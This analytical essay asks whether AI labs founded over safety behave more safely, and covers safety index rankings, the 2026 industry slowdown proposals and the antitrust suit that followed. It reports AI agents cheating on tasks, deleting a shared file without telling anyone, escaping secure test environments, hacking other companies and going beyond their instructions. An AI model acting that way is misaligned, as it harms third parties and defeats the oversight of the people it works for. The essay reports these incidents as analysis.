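If the eight companies were ranked at random, any of 70 sets of four could take the top four places. Only one of those sets consists of all four safety-founded labs, so that result would occur by chance 1.4 percent of the time. Another 16 sets contain exactly three of them, because there are four ways to choose the three labs and four ways to choose the other company. At least three would therefore reach the top four in 17 of 70 cases, or about 24 percent.

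In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI ranked fourth, so the safety-founded labs held the top four places. By July 2026, xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth. xAI's fall alone raised the probability of getting such a result by chance from 1 in 70 to about 1 in 4.

Adding up the ranks is more sensitive than counting places in the top four, which treats fifth place the same as eighth. Without Mistral, the safety-founded labs ranked first, second, third and seventh, which adds up to 13. Seven of the 70 possible sets of ranks add up to 13 or less, so a random ordering would produce a total this low 10 percent of the time.

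If xAI weren't counted as safety-founded, the three remaining safety-founded labs would hold the top three places, which has a 1 in 56 chance of happening at random. But anyone who reclassifies xAI after seeing its grade is choosing the groups to fit the result.

### What the grades measure

Half of each company's overall score comes from its safety framework, governance and information sharing. The evidence for these is mostly documents the company wrote about itself, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess what companies don't disclose, which usually includes how much they spend on protecting their models from theft.

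Some indicators come close to measuring the founding motive itself. Companies get credit if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, or if they endorse a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A lab can earn the credit for acknowledging risk through public statements alone.

Answering the institute's survey also counts. The five companies that answered took the top five places in the July ranking, which would happen by chance once in 126 rankings. Whether a company answered therefore predicts its place better than its founding motives do. Answering may have given the reviewers more to praise, or careful companies may be more willing to answer. The match is also fragile, since Z.ai beat Alibaba to fifth place by only 0.01 points.

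The grades for current harms depend more on conduct, because they cover test results, safeguards and real incidents. OpenAI and DeepMind got a C, only one step above the C- that Z.ai and Alibaba received. Their lead over the Chinese companies is much larger in safety frameworks and information sharing. So a good part of the safety-founded labs' advantage is in what they publish. This is still useful, because outsiders can't hold a company to a rule it hasn't published.

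### Tests of the models themselves

In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that doesn't depend on what labs disclose. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

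| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google DeepMind | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) reports most of these figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* and notes that the margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, came from developers including Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

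Safety-founded labs made both the best and the worst models in this test. DeepMind's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent despite sharing the same founding motive, so differences in training and size, or in release date, must matter a great deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 comparison by the research group FAR.AI, also found differences among safety-founded labs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse held up much better than xAI's and Google's.

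Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI committee that can delay a model's release, and OpenAI's models did best. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts, but it sells private tests to developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute found more cheating when it gave models hacking exercises with explicit rules. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested tried to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that rarely cheats in one test may therefore cheat more often in another.

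The two top-rated labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also had serious incidents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both labs got out of supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came after the index had stopped collecting evidence, so it couldn't affect the July grades. Both labs have some of the most capable agents and face close outside scrutiny. A lab with weaker agents and less scrutiny could look safer than it is.

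### xAI as the hardest case

Elon Musk was warning about AI years before most of the people who now run competing labs. He testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about it, though OpenAI's lawyer asked whether anyone else had said the meeting was about AI safety. In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from large AI developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Because it would have applied to xAI too, Musk's support is better evidence of concern than his speeches are. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, which Meta refused to sign.

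xAI was late to adopt its own safety rules. TechCrunch reported that the company published a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models, promised a revised version within three months and missed the deadline. The final version came out that August. Under it, xAI could release a model that lied in just under half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. That limit is very loose, but it is at least measurable, and the index's reviewers found that other companies lacked measurable limits.

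By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still saw serious gaps at xAI. They found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. xAI also hadn't reported testing whether its models could automate AI research. The reviewers did find some useful threat analysis in its framework.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests and published one about six weeks later. Google had taken three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, but the report was missing, as they said.

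Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network X, also caused a series of public scandals:

| Date | What Grok did | How xAI, X or Musk responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Blamed an "unauthorized modification", began publishing Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours |
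| December 2025 and January 2026 | Turned photographs of women and minors into sexualised images | Limited the tool to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing; Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors |

Publishing Grok's instructions was an improvement, and few companies do it. But the promised monitoring didn't prevent the July posts eight weeks later. The image scandal is harder to excuse as an accident, because users made the images with a feature that xAI had deliberately released. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, and the index's reviewers cited the images when they gave xAI a failing grade on current harms.

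At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading something racist doesn't make a person racist. When the lawyer asked what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", he replied, "Why would it be a card?" According to Axios, this is an informal name for a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, which xAI calls a model card. Musk may therefore have been objecting to the name rather than unaware of such reports.

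Musk could argue that a chatbot's offensive posts have little to do with the danger he warned about, human extinction. He also considers it dangerous to train an AI to be politically correct. This defence is weaker against xAI's failing grade for existential safety, which does concern extinction.

xAI is also the lab where outsiders had the least power to override the founder. DeepMind's founders had to answer to Google, while Musk controls xAI's parent company. If a founder's fear were enough to make a lab careful, it should have worked there. Competition may have overridden it, since xAI started years behind its rivals. Or Musk may have cared more about who controlled AI than about how carefully they built it.

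### Other differences between the companies

American companies scored best and Chinese companies worst in the December 2025 index, The Independent reported. Without the Chinese companies and Mistral, five companies remain, and only Meta wasn't founded over safety. Meta came fourth, but it would finish fourth or fifth by chance 40 percent of the time, so this comparison provides very little evidence either way.

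**Regulation.** The Chinese government regulates AI directly, and Chinese companies may tell officials things they don't publish. The reviewers received a guide to Chinese law to help them allow for this. In the West, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which gave them a reason to do so unrelated to their founders. But strict laws don't guarantee a good score, since Mistral is based in the European Union and came last.

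Young companies have had less time to build safety teams and write policies. The three companies that failed overall all started in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. If age made no difference, the chance of the three youngest taking the bottom three places would be 1 in 84. But Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, when it was about the same age as xAI was when it finished its own, and Anthropic had fewer examples to copy.

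Wealth may explain part of the gap between Google's and DeepSeek's scores, since testing takes money and staff time. It can't explain why Meta scores below Anthropic, which was much poorer for most of its history, or why xAI scores so badly despite SpaceX's backing.

**Customers.** Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to want documents and predictable models. Meta and xAI run social networks, where people use chatbots for entertainment. Meta and the three Chinese developers have also released open-weight models, which can lower their scores in safety tests. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index of how well models refuse harmful requests. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This reflects how a determined attacker could use them, but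 a business decision to share models therefore affects the score. Fear of misuse may have partly shaped founders' decisions about whether to share models, so the customer and motive explanations overlap.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought its methods with them, so the two labs aren't independent evidence. Counting them as one case leaves seven companies, three of them founded over safety. In July 2026, at least two of those three ranked in the top three, which would happen by chance 37 percent of the time.

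Reviewers who share the founders' fears may give more credit to labs that talk about the same dangers. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and Stuart Russell testified for Musk about the dangers of a race. Existential safety also makes up a sixth of the index's total score, and a rater more worried about privacy or discrimination would divide the score differently. But shared beliefs don't guarantee a good grade. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, and its reviewers still gave his company a failing grade.

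### Does the kind of fear matter more?

The founders of the four safety-founded labs had different concerns. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg feared the technology itself, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's handling of it, while OpenAI and xAI were founded mainly to counter rival labs. The race model predicts that labs founded to counter rivals will take more risks.

The July ranking weakly supports this. Anthropic came first and DeepMind third, while OpenAI came second and xAI came seventh if Mistral is excluded. But two of the six possible pairs of these four labs have a combined rank at least as good as Anthropic and DeepMind's, so chance alone would favour those two labs at least this much one time in three.

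OpenAI is the main problem for the theory. It rushed some of its tests and still ranked second in the index. Its founders also feared the technology and hired researchers early on to work on its dangers. Some of those researchers later left for Anthropic, but OpenAI kept publishing safety tests, and its employees have repeatedly protested in public when they thought it was being careless. xAI had a founder with similar fears and an outside safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, but by 2026 the index's reviewers could find little sign of staff assigned to address those fears.

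## Can labs founded as rivals agree to slow down?

If the founders' quarrels still drove their labs' decisions, cooperation between the labs should be rare and should break down once it made one of them lose its lead. Before 2026, the labs cooperated more often than this suggests, but only in ways that slowed them down little.

### Early cooperation

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they made voluntary commitments to the White House. The forum pays for safety research and lets its members compare methods. In 2025 the members also agreed to tell each other about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous new capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI could evidently work together two and a half years after the split, but membership did not require either company to delay a model.

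A merger would have gone much further than an agreement to slow down. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Sam Altman asked Dario Amodei to replace him and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei declined both offers. Sutskever later testified that the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The episode is weak evidence about enmity between the labs, because Altman, whom Anthropic's founders distrusted, had just lost his job.

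In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong. Letting a competitor publish unflattering findings takes some trust, but the companies had already released these models, so a bad result could not delay a launch.

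The arrangement also survived a commercial dispute that summer. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service but said it would still allow safety tests.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The next month, employees of several labs signed a statement that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing down alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, puts the number of signatories at 1,134. They could not commit their employers to anything, but so many people at competing companies signed that the founders' quarrels probably matter less to the staff than to the founders.

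OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, and by August OpenAI had paused some of its training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about extinction. On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He acknowledges that Anthropic had milder incidents, and wants every lab to act as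 if the attack had happened to it.

He also explains why he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He thinks a year or two of extra work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

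His plan has three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

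Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could make a later agreement credible to founders who don't trust each other.

Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Musk therefore had a business reason to be friendly, but the deal also shows that he is willing to supply a rival with computing power.

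Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a standards body like the one Amodei suggested as a mediator. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. Their cooperation had therefore begun before Amodei's public appeal.

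OpenAI also decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This let Anthropic seek public investors without competition from OpenAI, but it is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It might also have been a bad time for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, because its agents had just attacked another business.

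### The antitrust suit

Labs say they can't slow down alone, but American competition law makes it risky for them to coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and some lawyers think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and three times their losses. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

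*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the labs were already working together. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

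The plaintiffs' case has an obvious weakness. Executives who publicly agree that AI should slow down have not necessarily agreed with each other to slow it, and Anthropic made the commitment it announced that month on its own. But the suit may discourage cooperation, because any lab that offers to slow down if its rivals do could be giving the plaintiffs evidence.

Lehane compared the labs to airlines, which are allowed to share sensitive safety information, and said he did not expect to need a waiver. The comparison covers only some of what Amodei wants. Airlines can tell each other about a faulty part, but that doesn't mean they can agree to run fewer flights. Labs could probably share information about a dangerous behaviour in their models with little legal risk, but agreeing to delay the next generation of models is closer to agreeing to cut flights.

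Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because regulation can protect them from new competitors. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. In July, a Republican and a Democratic senator had introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

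### Washington and China

President Trump rejected a slowdown in late September, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reports that the one-page document calls for four levels of checks on the companies, including outside evaluations and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord gives evaluators wider backing but states no penalty for labs that break it. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

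Congress had more demanding proposals. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the leading labs, and a Senate plan that would reportedly let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models. But Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who was helping to write the Senate plan, said passing anything soon would be challenging.

Even if American labs agreed among themselves, they could still worry about China. Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles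 but left each side its deterrent.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline is much easier to accept than a limit on the pace of AI development, because neither country has to slow down or reveal how far its research has got.

Amodei's position on China also makes a speed limit harder to negotiate. He wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. China would have to accept a limit from a country that was also trying to hold it back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions anyway. If so, fear of China isn't a good reason for American labs to refuse a modest slowdown.

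### What had changed by December

OpenAI halted training again in late September after its agents escaped a secure test environment for a second time, despite the improvements it made after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI had also just disclosed that agents searching government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

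Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January at the earliest. It wants the time to protect the next generation of models from theft and improve their alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision.

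Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay Anthropic announced applied only to pretraining, so the company could presumably keep improving its existing models.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause is to last until the company has better classifiers for blocking misuse, and some launches have slipped. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving more than 100 staff into safety and security, including some of its most senior capabilities staff. Dozens of technical staff had moved in the previous months.

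Under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. If it trained four such models a year, the rule would keep its newest model out of that research for eight weeks a year. The research would be delayed by less than that because researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

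The companies' steps and proposals differ in how much they depend on others:

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Each lab alone | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI promised the same |
| Training pause after agents escaped | OpenAI alone | Announced in September |
| Release pause, pretraining delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic alone | In effect |
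| Common limits on the pace of progress | Labs together, perhaps with an antitrust waiver | Proposed |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | All frontier labs | Proposed by OpenAI, with no threshold |
| Power to block unsafe models | Congress | Requested by Anthropic |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Congress, and later other governments | Requested by Anthropic |

The labs had kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than two months after its second pause, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. The next day, Amodei announced the delay and asked Congress to limit that kind of progress by law.

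OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than have humans lose control over the future, and they want every frontier lab to say the same.

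OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Labs could compare scores if they used the same text and counted words the same way. But perplexity doesn't measure how well a model can hack or whether it follows its instructions, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

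Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI does suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But until the labs agree on a number and an enforcer, the proposal doesn't require OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is a good argument for common rules and suggests that it doesn't want to keep pausing alone.

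### Why did the leaders change course?

Amodei presents the slowdown as a return to Anthropic's founding purpose. He writes in his second essay that the founders wanted to show that careful development was possible, and to build AI "at the pace needed to get it right". The pretraining delay is the best evidence for this account, because Anthropic gave up time while its competitors continued, and no accident had forced it to. But Anthropic hadn't promised such a delay beforehand, and it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when the news could no longer reduce the amount raised by the offering. The founders and employees still had a lot to lose if the share price fell.

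Amodei also says a careful lab can influence others through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that the company is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, which encourages rivals to join both races. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field.

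Incidents and public anger explain the timing better than founding motives do. OpenAI stopped training twice, each time after its agents had escaped. Amodei published his first essay in the week of Coxon's resignation, amid what Berkowitz describes as a surge of public and congressional outrage. He had already asked for a law in June, so the resignation and the outrage can't have created his concern. But Anthropic announced most of its own restrictions only after the outcry.

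Critics suspect that the leaders mainly want to protect their position. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He also doubts Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, because the supervisors can rely on government penalties. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, calls the leading labs' plan "a cartel by another name".

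Self-interest doesn't fully explain Amodei's record on slowing down. A slowdown would suit a company in the lead, and Amodei himself writes that a coordinated one would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But in 2023 Anthropic was behind, and a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have helped it catch up, yet by his account he thought a pause made little sense. Altman's support is also hard to explain by self-interest, because a slowdown that preserved the existing order would have left OpenAI behind Anthropic.

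Depending on the rules, both companies could still gain at the expense of smaller ones, as Gomez fears. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to the top labs, so it would burden them more than Cohere, while a licensing system that every developer had to pay for would burden Cohere more. Amodei's latest proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

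Anthropic's delay also has commercial benefits. Better security protects the company's most valuable property from theft, and better classifiers could spare it the kind of lawsuit OpenAI now faces. But Anthropic could have done this work while pretraining went ahead. By also postponing training, it risked part of its lead, and neither OpenAI nor Google had promised to wait.
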